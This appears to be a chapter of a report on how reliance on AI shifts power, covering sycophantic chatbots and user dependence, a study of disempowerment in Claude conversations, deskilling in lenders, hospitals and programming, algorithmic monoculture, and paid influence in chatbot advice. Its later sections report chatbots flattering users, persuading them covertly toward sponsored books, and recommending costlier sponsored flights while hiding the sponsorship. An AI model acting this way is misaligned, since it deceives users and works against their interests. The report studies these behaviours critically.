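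These experiments had no neutral condition. The researchers tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. Some of the gap could therefore come from disapproving replies making people more contrite, so the figures don't measure how much an agreeable chatbot influences people compared with no advice. The "dependence" in the paper's title is also weaker than the word suggests, because participants only said, after a single exchange, that they would use the adviser again.

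People also pick agreeable advisers when they have a choice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, let 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the agreeable one, typically because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity.

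A chatbot that takes any firm position, even one that challenges the user, seems to attract requests for verdicts. The same team ran a three-week trial of agreeable, challenging and neutral chatbots, and Cheng, Lam and colleagues later counted the oracle messages in it. These made up 5.4% of messages to the agreeable chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. The share rose significantly over the three weeks only among people with the agreeable chatbot.

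When a chatbot agrees with the woman, it doesn't change her mind, but the provider gains her trust. It could later use that trust for something else, such as recommending a counselling app that pays for referrals. She might not examine the recommendation closely. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. But the provider's power would depend on whether trust won by flattery carries over to advice that a user would otherwise have resisted, which the experiments on sycophancy did not test.

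### Other advisers and one's own judgement

Friends can correct what a flattering chatbot says if the user still talks to them. In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to no chatbot or to one of three chatbots, including an agreeable one and a neutral one. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Participants generally still preferred to ask people close to them, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the agreeable chatbot than among those with the neutral one. Those with the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), but they spent no less time with other people.

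Staff at Google DeepMind found a similar shift over a shorter period. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants came to rate it as more competent and became slightly more inclined to take its advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with asking people fell in two of the three groups. It did not fall in the third, whose chatbot used a questionnaire participants had filled in beforehand, perhaps because that chatbot seemed more like a machine. Everybody in the trial used AI, so the chatbot may not have caused the fall; spending several days dwelling on relationship troubles could also put people off asking their friends.

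Whether reliance also weakens people's confidence in their own judgement is much less clear. Buijsman and colleagues call this metacognitive deskilling, but their evidence comes mainly from doctors and other professionals. Akbulut and colleagues found that personalising a chatbot made no difference to people's general belief in their own abilities, but this doesn't show whether chatbots in general affect it. Self-doubt may also lead people to rely on AI in the first place. One person who donated chat histories for *LLMs as Oracles* explained their habit of asking AI what to do by saying "I doubt myself a LOT".

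### A week of conversations with Claude

Experiments can show that a chatbot changes attitudes, but not how often serious deference occurs in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure that in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

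The researchers count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not really her own, or acts against her values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's true values, so the researchers rated the *potential* for three kinds of distortion. Reality distortion potential is the chance that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs, as when the chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users delegate moral questions to the chatbot, for example by asking whether they are good people. Action distortion potential arises when users let the chatbot make or carry out decisions that ought to reflect their values.

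A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each count. Finally, the researchers had models group and summarise similar cases to describe common patterns without exposing anyone's chats. When the researchers compared the larger model's ratings with a human's, over 95% were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones.

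Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

Personal topics had much higher rates. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in roughly 5% of those on health and on society. The rate for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use, was below 1%. Most often, the chatbot endorsed what users already believed rather than inventing information. These beliefs were frequently about what another person was thinking or feeling. The chatbot also wrote complete messages to partners and relatives, which users seemed to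 send unchanged.

The researchers separately rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, including reliance on the chatbot and a tendency to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Severe cases of treating the chatbot as an authority, in which users submit to it completely, were notably rarer but occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. In the 539 conversations that the researchers analysed for this tendency, users most often cast the chatbot as an expert or mentor. Some called it "Master". The classifier had flagged some conversations by mistake, because the user was the one giving orders.

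They also examined 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance. Most of these users had some human support, but about a quarter had none left or had rejected it. Some asked whether to shower or eat first, and some were distressed about message limits. Such users may be dependent in the full sense, because they would struggle if the provider changed or withdrew the service. The signs of harm became more common as the ratings for each of the four conditions rose, but this is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction.

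A conversation can have high potential for disempowerment without any harm occurring. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows. That creates potential for disempowerment even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest. Similarly, a chatbot could draft a message that says exactly what the woman wanted to tell her partner. The researchers found signs of actual distortion less often, in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions, and found none for value judgements. Some users regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". The true rates could well be higher, since somebody who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot.

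To look for a trend, the researchers also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for a limited time. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months, and the timing does not show that the models caused it. Personal topics became more common, but this cannot fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also produce such a trend by making fewer obvious mistakes. If fewer people clicked thumbs down on broken code, for example,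 personal conversations would make up more of the rated sample even if they hadn't changed.

### Training on approval

The same ratings suggest how training might reward deference. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false also got a higher share. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values, often including regret, were rated well below average. Users seem to give lower ratings when they notice harm, but to miss some of the harm in conversations they rate highly.

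Suppose the woman asks the chatbot who is right about the spare room. It could say that she is, or ask what she is afraid of losing. If she and most other raters prefer the verdict, the next version of the chatbot will give more verdicts, and users will get used to them and ask for them more often.

Sharma and colleagues tested part of this loop. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that took over a user's judgement, and drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best from larger and larger batches. If the reward model favoured answers that took over the user's judgement, it should have picked more of them as the batches grew. Their share hardly changed, so the reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers, at least on these artificial prompts.

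Raters' preferences also depend on what the provider asks them. Cheng, Lam and colleagues retrained some small models to give fewer verdicts and showed the answers to 200 people. People chose the original models' answers, which gave verdicts, when asked simply which they preferred, but chose the retrained models' answers when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation.

A provider can change how often a model gives verdicts without retraining it. In the same study, models gave fewer verdicts when the researchers added a line to each prompt saying that the user hoped to work the matter out alone, and more when the line said that the user wanted a quick answer. A provider could put either line in the system prompt to adjust how much deference its chatbot invites, though this finding does not show that any company has done so for profit.

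Cheng, Lee and colleagues think developers have little incentive to reduce flattery, because it keeps people coming back. That may be too pessimistic about blatant flattery. They cite a BBC report about a ChatGPT update that was withdrawn in 2025 after it made the chatbot "dangerously" sycophantic. Milder flattery, which users enjoy and mistake for fairness, is less likely to cause an outcry.

### When deference is reasonable

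People defer to others constantly, and often rightly. Sharma and colleagues do not consider deference a problem in itself, and they give the example of people with GPS, who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still get where they want to go. Buijsman and colleagues make a similar point about programmers who write less code unaided but produce better code with AI. Giving up some autonomy in one task can increase a person's autonomy overall. If the woman lets the chatbot handle her dispute with the electricity company, she has more time and patience for her dispute with her partner.

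Buijsman and colleagues are more worried about people losing control over their decisions and values. Somebody who asks a chatbot what to want from a relationship may be handing over the choice of goal, which a GPS user keeps by choosing the destination.

Advice can also give people options they would never have heard of. A nineteen-year-old whose parents have always owned their home may learn from a chatbot that a landlord cannot keep the deposit without a reason. He is better off even if he follows the advice without question. For the heavy users of Claude who have no other support, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a forum of strangers or nobody, so comparing it with a wise and available friend would be unfair. But people without good advisers are also the least likely to find out when the chatbot is wrong.

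People who ask an AI for a verdict do not always follow it. *LLMs as Oracles* cites research on coin flips in which people's feelings about the result reflected what they already preferred. The woman might read that she should leave, feel dismayed, and realise that she wants to stay. This works best if the answer leaves room for her own reaction, and a confident, flattering answer may not.

People do not accept all the advice they are given. Akbulut and colleagues mention an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. They also cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. Sharma and colleagues report that this study found no lasting improvement in well-being. The benefits of taking personal advice from AI are therefore no better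 established than the harms.

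## Reliance on AI in firms and public bodies

Nobody reviews the advice the woman takes about her partner. A lender deciding on her mortgage has more safeguards, at least on paper. One employee reads the application, another signs it off, the file records their reasons, and a refused applicant can complain. These safeguards should make organisations harder to steer than individuals, but they cost money, and a good AI system makes them seem unnecessary.

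### Credit approval at a small lender

An imaginary lender has six underwriters, who judge whether applicants are likely to repay. In the first year, using AI is optional. An underwriter reads the payslips and bank statements, reaches a view, writes half a page of reasons, and may ask the AI whether she has missed anything. If the AI provider shut down overnight, she would work a little more slowly.

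In the second year, the system puts a recommendation at the top of every file. The lender saves time but loses an independent check, because the underwriter now sees an answer before forming her own. Suppose she used to disagree with the system on twelve files in a hundred and now disagrees on two. Her manager may conclude that the system has improved, but disagreements would also fall if she had stopped reading the payslips.

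Next, the lender loses its record of how its underwriters reason. Since they nearly always agree with the system, the lender lets it write the reasons for each decision too. The files look complete, but the system generates those reasons to accompany its recommendation, and they may not describe what led to it. After three years, the lender has no recent examples of human judgement for training a new employee or testing a rival provider's model.

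Organizations lose skills as people leave. When two underwriters retire, the lender does not replace them because the system handles the easy files that beginners used to learn on. By the sixth year, the only employee who has ever approved a loan from the documents alone works in another department.

Then the couple apply, and the system refuses them because of the unpaid debt, which is their bank's mistake. In the first year, an underwriter would have read the bank's letter of apology and approved the loan. Now the lender has no one who can contest the system's answer. The employee who answers the phone can resubmit the application and read out the reasons on her screen. She has the formal right to overrule the system, but she has never judged a loan herself, and her manager would ask why she thought she knew better.

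It is now as dependent on its provider as the mortgage brokerage, so a contract that let it leave at a month's notice would help it very little. Each step saved money, and none required the provider to do anything underhand.

A council that used AI to allocate social housing could lose the same things, and the people it refused would be worse off than the couple, who can at least try another lender. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that automated systems in banking, hiring and criminal justice have left the people they judge less able to contest decisions. The report makes this argument in general terms, though, and does not trace how any one office lost the ability to correct a mistake.

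### Endoscopists on days without AI

Loss of skill is the easiest of these to measure, and the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the centres used the AI on some dates and not on others, so the researchers could see how doctors who were used to it managed without it.

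In the three months before AI was introduced, 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies they did without AI fell to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the fall.

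The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with the AI on, compared with 22.4% with it off and 28.4% before they had any AI. They did better with the AI on than off, but no better than before they had it. A firm that tests its AI by switching it off for a week could therefore overestimate the AI's value if reliance has made its staff worse at the work.

The fall has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The fall was also largest at the centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy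 hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), saw several reasons not to blame AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this Polish research.

It also cannot show that the loss lasts, because the doctors were still using AI on other days. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed before a period with AI, during it, and after the AI was taken away. The table gives the share of these colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

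| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary and fade once the AI is gone. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI much, since it did not help them find more polyps. The inexperienced doctors had gained well over a year of practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and a few of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that learning with AI improved trainees' later performance, but it followed only six doctors.

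On this evidence, experts who keep practising may lose some skill while they use AI, but probably recover it. The lender is worse off because its experts have left, whereas a hospital that gave up its AI would still employ endoscopists.

### Programmers who did not learn

An organisation can also lose a skill because its new staff never learn it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

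The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, which means finding out why code fails. The programmers without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them on their own, which probably helped them learn.

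Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write everything. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups were tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the seven may simply have been better learners. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a similar split in a trial with 211 people. Access to an assistant *raised* later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with the gains concentrated among those who had asked for explanations. Those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

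Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about an hour, so it provides little evidence about lasting dependence. The programmers with AI might have caught up after a week of using Trio at work. Still, the experiment suggests how the lender could end up with junior staff who cannot judge a file even after processing thousands, especially if the lender rewards speed.

Telling staff to practise unaided might not be enough. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings. These participants were crowd workers, who had good reason to finish quickly, but many employees do too.

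### AI companies as their own customers

AI companies have delegated more of their own work to AI than most firms have. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Part of the rise may be due to researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

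These figures measure delegation, which does not necessarily destroy skill. A smaller change at OpenAI is closer to what happened at the lender. OpenAI's researchers used to ask colleagues for help with technical problems on an internal channel. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, traffic there has fallen as agents take over the debugging, and one team has reportedly stopped its staffed support sessions. This is efficient, but the colleagues who answered the questions probably learned from doing so too.

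OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that in another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Few organisations have come this close to measuring their dependence on AI. But the questions were hypothetical, and people are often willing to give up a lot for a tool they could manage without.

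Human skill still matters at OpenAI. The researchers who worked on pre-training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of the model's central ideas. Agents' work can look finished but contain mistakes that need a lot of correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Somebody has to find those mistakes, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users were weakest at debugging.

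Both companies own the systems they rely on. Anthropic can retrain Claude or keep an old version running for as long as it likes, and no outsider can raise the price. A bank that delegated as much work to Claude would have none of that protection. The figures show how deep reliance can become within a few months, but they are not examples of subordination.

### The same model at every lender

The couple can apply to other lenders, but this won't help if those lenders use the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan studied this situation in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop and can lose everything to one disease.

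Suppose 1,000 people who would all repay a loan each apply to three lenders. At each lender, human underwriters wrongly refuse 10% of them, and the lenders' mistakes are unrelated. That makes 300 wrongful refusals, but all three lenders refuse only about one applicant (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If the lenders instead adopt a single model that wrongly refuses only 5%, wrongful refusals halve to 150, but all three lenders refuse the same 50 people.

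The real difference would be smaller. Human underwriters make some of the same mistakes as each other because they read the same credit records and share some prejudices, and lenders that share a model may still set different thresholds.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than each firm's own staff. Suppose two firms each hire one person from the same three applicants, two equally good and one bad, and toss a coin for who picks first. Each firm's recruiters, judging independently, rank the bad applicant first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%. The algorithm ranks him first only 5% of the time, second 45% and last 50%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, so one of them hires the bad applicant 50% of the time, compared with 48% if both rely on their own recruiters.

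If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on one list, so the bad applicant gets a job 50% of the time. If both use their recruiters, the firm that picks second assesses the remaining applicants afresh, and he gets a job 48% of the time. The firms would do slightly better together if both used recruiters, but neither has a reason to switch back to recruiters on its own, because its risk of hiring him would rise from 25% to about 27%.

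A loss of two percentage points is fairly small. A later theoretical paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), proves a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms act on advice in their own interest. It concludes that monoculture does not seem a grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit its model. However, overall welfare is a sum, so a credit market could do well by that measure while the same 50 people never got a loan.

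*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people, on data sets that researchers use to study fairness in algorithms. Sharing training data reliably made bad outcomes more concentrated on the same individuals. Results were mixed, and depended on the method of adaptation, when systems shared a foundation model, which is a large general model that developers adapt to particular jobs. So two lenders with the same provider will not necessarily refuse the same people. However, the experiments did not follow real applicants from one lender to the next.

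When many organisations rely on the same AI model, its provider has more power than any single contract gives it. If most lenders in a country used one model, the provider could update it and change who gets a mortgage at all of them on the same day.

### Completing a task and holding authority

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about handing far more decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who said some employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving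 cars, which they think should replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer.

Mills connected this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions that lives and safety depend on. Mills also noted that Amodei believes people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions than AI would. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

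Executives at rival companies objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch", The Straits Times reported. His colleague Dean Ball told Axios that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

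In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei rejected the suggestion that he wants to surrender human free will and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task. He considers government by AI a terrible idea for the same reason he rejects autocracy. He argues that people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, even if an autocrat made better decisions, which he doubts.

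He said he has mixed views on automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. Automation can save lives, but he would consider limits on AI that builds its own successors and slower deployment where jobs are at risk. He also thinks people will want to keep some activities for themselves. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same automation, and pointed to Anthropic's refusal to let its models run autonomous weapons, which started its dispute with the Pentagon.

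He has a point about the rivals, since OpenAI's own figures show it delegating more work every month. But his distinction is hard to apply to an organisation like the lender. Approving a loan is a task, and the software that does it is not a government. Yet if most lenders used the same model for that task, it would largely determine who can buy a home, without any legislature having voted on it. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the two questions.

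The lender could use the same software in its second year and its sixth, and give an employee the final say in both. In the second year, an underwriter who had the bank's letter could still approve the couple's loan and defend her decision to her manager. By the sixth, the software's recommendations effectively decide loans, although nobody chose to give the software that authority.

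## Paid influence on what people buy

The small lender's software came to decide loans even though its provider had no stake in who got one. Advertising would give a provider a stake in what users choose. If a mortgage lender pays the chatbot's provider for every borrower who clicks through to its application form, the provider earns more when the couple pick that lender, whether or not the loan suits them.

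### Ads, order, wording and questions

A sponsor can reach the couple through an ad that is separate from the answer. The chatbot compares fixed and variable rates as it would without the ad, and a labelled box underneath promotes a lender. The couple can skip the box, as they might skip the ads on a search page.

The provider could instead put the sponsor first in a list of five lenders and describe all five in the same plain terms. This would be display bias, the practice of ordering options on a screen to favour the screen's owner. Airlines that owned flight-booking systems did this decades ago. Order can matter even if nobody pays for it. According to ProMarket, chatbots tend to draw shoppers towards established top brands, which often cost more because people know the name, while traditional shopping searches favour bestsellers.

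The chatbot can also favour a sponsor through its wording. It might call the sponsor's loan ideal for first-time buyers and mention that a rival's customers complain about delays. Honest advisers also praise some loans and warn about others, so the couple cannot tell from such comments alone whether a sponsor paid for them.

Clarifying questions are the least obvious way to influence what people buy. A Bocconi University article about a study with colleagues from Stanford and Reddit describes someone who asks an AI assistant to recommend a restaurant. The assistant asks whether they prefer meat or fish, whether they want somewhere elegant or informal, and what their budget is. Each question is reasonable, but the user ends up feeling that the assistant chose the restaurant.

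If an AI asked the couple three yes-or-no questions about their mortgage, and each answer ruled out half of the remaining lenders, the list would shrink from forty lenders to five. Questions about early repayment and local branches would leave a different five from questions about fees and speed. A provider that wanted to keep a particular lender on the list could choose its questions accordingly, and could still tell the couple only true things about the five that remained.

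### Two thousand readers choose an e-book

The best evidence on order and wording comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). It reports two experiments run in January and February 2026 with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a shopping assistant built on one of five leading models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

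The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Because the selection was random, the quality of the sponsored books cannot explain a higher figure.

The first of five groups used a search page that listed sponsored books at the top without a label. In the second group, a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the third, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The fourth group got the same persuasion, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on the sponsored books. In the fifth, the chatbot had instructions to persuade participants without letting them notice.

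| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The first two groups did not differ significantly, so moving from a search page to a chatbot, with sponsored books first in both, had little or no effect on what people chose. When the chatbot tried to persuade people, the share who picked a sponsored book was 34 percentage points higher than with the neutral chatbot, so persuasion changed the choice of roughly one participant in three. The five models did not differ significantly from one another, so this ability does not seem limited to one company's product.

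Salvi and colleagues also studied how the models promoted sponsored books. Nearly all of the models praised these books lavishly, and they often tied them to what the reader had said about their tastes. They rarely made claims up outright. Praise did not predict very well whether people chose a sponsored book, perhaps because almost every conversation contained it. People were more likely to choose one when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or gave them only a flat line or two. On average, the chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. The models chose these tactics themselves in response to each conversation, so the comparison does not prove which tactic worked. But if playing down the alternatives did sway people, the couple should worry more about the lenders the chatbot passes over quickly than about a lender it praises.

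The warning and labels reduced the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The two groups took part in separate experiments a few weeks apart, so this comparison is a little less reliable than the others. The models kept persuading as before and sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Few participants noticed that the chatbot was favouring sponsored books. Each participant's detection score is the percentage of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. In the group with open persuasion, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured. The labelled group's score of 35.1% seems low, given that the labels identified the sponsored books. Some participants may have seen the labels but considered them normal rather than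 a bias worth reporting.

### Would they rather have a dollar?

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take one dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 points in each group that had faced persuasion and by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, but hardly changed among those who had used the search page. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid out the retail price, but participants made their choices expecting a book.)

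Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot created real conviction, since people who felt pushed into a choice would have quickly taken the cash. That may be right, but about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so most of them cannot have cared much which book they had picked. People who are nearly indifferent are easy to steer and lose little by it.

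A chatbot's influence could be weaker or stronger when the couple choose a mortgage. They would lose far more from a bad choice, so they would probably look harder. But they also know much less about loans than a keen reader knows about novels, and they can't judge a lender from a brief description the way a reader can judge a novel from its cover and plot summary. The experiment lasted one session and covered only e-books, so it doesn't show which difference matters more. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), an earlier behavioural experiment, also found that chatbots could shift consumers' preferences significantly. That makes the direction of the effect more credible but doesn't establish its size for a large purchase.

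### A hint in the system prompt

Whereas the persuasive chatbots had explicit instructions, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied how models respond to a weaker instruction. They set up an assistant for a fictional flight-booking site that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it to. When a user asked for a flight, the model had two options, a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

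Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced several of them.

The researchers also tested other kinds of conflict, based partly on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, such as being truthful and giving as much information as the listener needs. In one test, the user asked the model to book a flight with an unsponsored airline they had already chosen. Grok 4.1 interrupted with a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 about nine times in ten. Models rarely lied about the flights, but they often left out information. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored in 89% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%. So a model that seldom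 promotes sponsors may still not tell users which of its suggestions are paid for.

The models' behaviour can be defended to the extent that they were following instructions. A travel site may ask its human staff to mention partner airlines, and few people would call an employee corrupt for doing so. But this defence shifts responsibility to whoever writes the system prompt, which the user cannot see. Wu and colleagues note that some of the behaviour, such as hiding a sponsorship, could break US rules against deceptive advertising.

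On average, the models also recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1%) than to those who seemed disadvantaged (48.6%). *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this part on GPT-3.5 Turbo with exact figures for the user's money and the site's commission. At a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of users with $500 and 93% of users with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed these figures by at most 5 percentage points, so the user's wealth affected the recommendations far more than the commission did.

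This may be considerate, since wasting $700 hurts a poor traveller more than a rich one. But a vague hint was also enough to produce different advice for different people, though nobody had written a rule about wealth.

### What ChatGPT shows

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. By late October it had expanded them to 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run at least one campaign, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. About 60,000 advertisers were active in early October, according to research cited in AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*. More expensive plans carry no ads, and people on the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

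The ads normally appear below an answer. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it matches them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past interactions with ads. If several advertisers qualify, the most relevant one appears first. Advertisers see total views and clicks but not conversations. They can pay per view or per click, and OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click, as Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports.

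In November, outside companies began auctioning ChatGPT ad space that OpenAI had not sold itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sumó a Magnite y PubMatic para vender los anuncios de ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI still decides where and when each ad appears.

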